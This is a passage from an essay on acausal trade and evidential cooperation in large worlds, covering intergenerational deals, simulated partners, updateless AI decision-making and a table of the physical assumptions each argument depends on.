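Past and future people are also possible partners in a small world. An earlier generation may make sacrifices because it foresees that a later one will finish its projects. The later generation has already benefited by the time it has to do its part, rather like Parfit's hitchhiker when he reaches town. The earlier generation affects the later one causally, so only the return depends on prediction. Other civilisations may also appear later. According to the *Annotated bibliography*, Milan Ćirković argues that the universe becomes more hospitable to life as it ages. If so, we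 may see no other civilisations today only because we are early.

Simulated agents could also be partners, as in Matolcsi's scheme, since a small universe may still contain someone able to run simulations. But a lone civilisation could trade this way only with its own members or with machines they had built.

Deals that rest on the prior alone don't depend on the size of the universe, because an updateless agent would keep them even after learning that it was alone. This creates a difficulty for Oesterheld, who suggests building AIs that can work out ECL for themselves, partly because an AI might discover that no other agents exist and stop wasting resources on them. He also favours updateless decision-making, and an updateless AI that gave enough prior weight to a crowded universe might go on compromising with agents it knew didn't exist. An AI that stopped would be letting what it had learned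 about the universe override its prior, at least on this question.

### What each argument needs from physics

| Argument for acausal trade | What has to be true of the world | How contested this is |
|---|---|---|
| ECL | There are a great many civilisations, some of which reason as we do | Open. Infinite space is a mainstream model, but nobody can see beyond our horizon |
| Trade with civilisations in the observable universe | At least one other exists there | Heavily contested. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone at 38% to 85%, and Baak and Snoek think it much lower |
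| Trade between quantum branches | The many-worlds interpretation is correct | Contested. In informal polls, 10% to 50% of physicists accept it |
| Trade with every possible agent, all of them real | All possible worlds exist | Highly contested, and hard to see how any observation could test it |
| Trade with someone who may be simulating us | Someone real runs such simulations | Unknown, and hard to rule out from inside |
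| Correlated choices among people on Earth | Other people exist | Uncontested. The dispute is over how strongly their choices are correlated |
| Cooperation between generations | People lived before us or will live after us | Uncontested for the past. The future depends on whether humanity survives |
| Deals from the prior alone | Nothing beyond the agent itself | No physical dispute. The disagreement is over whether non-actual benefits count |

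Only one of the claims that reality is large has to be true for distant trade to be possible. If someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to infinite space and 0.3 to many-worlds, and treats them as independent, they should assign 0.65 to at least one being true.

Many-worlds adds less to trade with aliens than the table may suggest. Branches that split from ours recently contain people much like us, and some have weights comparable to our own. But suppose quantum chance decides whether life begins, and the chance of its beginning anywhere else in the observable universe was one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The branches with aliens then have only about 10<sup>−30</sup> of the total weight. An agent that cares about branches in proportion to their weight should discount help from those aliens by the same factor, so it is no better off than in a single universe where they had a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance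 of existing. If life is that rare and space is finite, trade between branches would mostly be with agents in other versions of human history.
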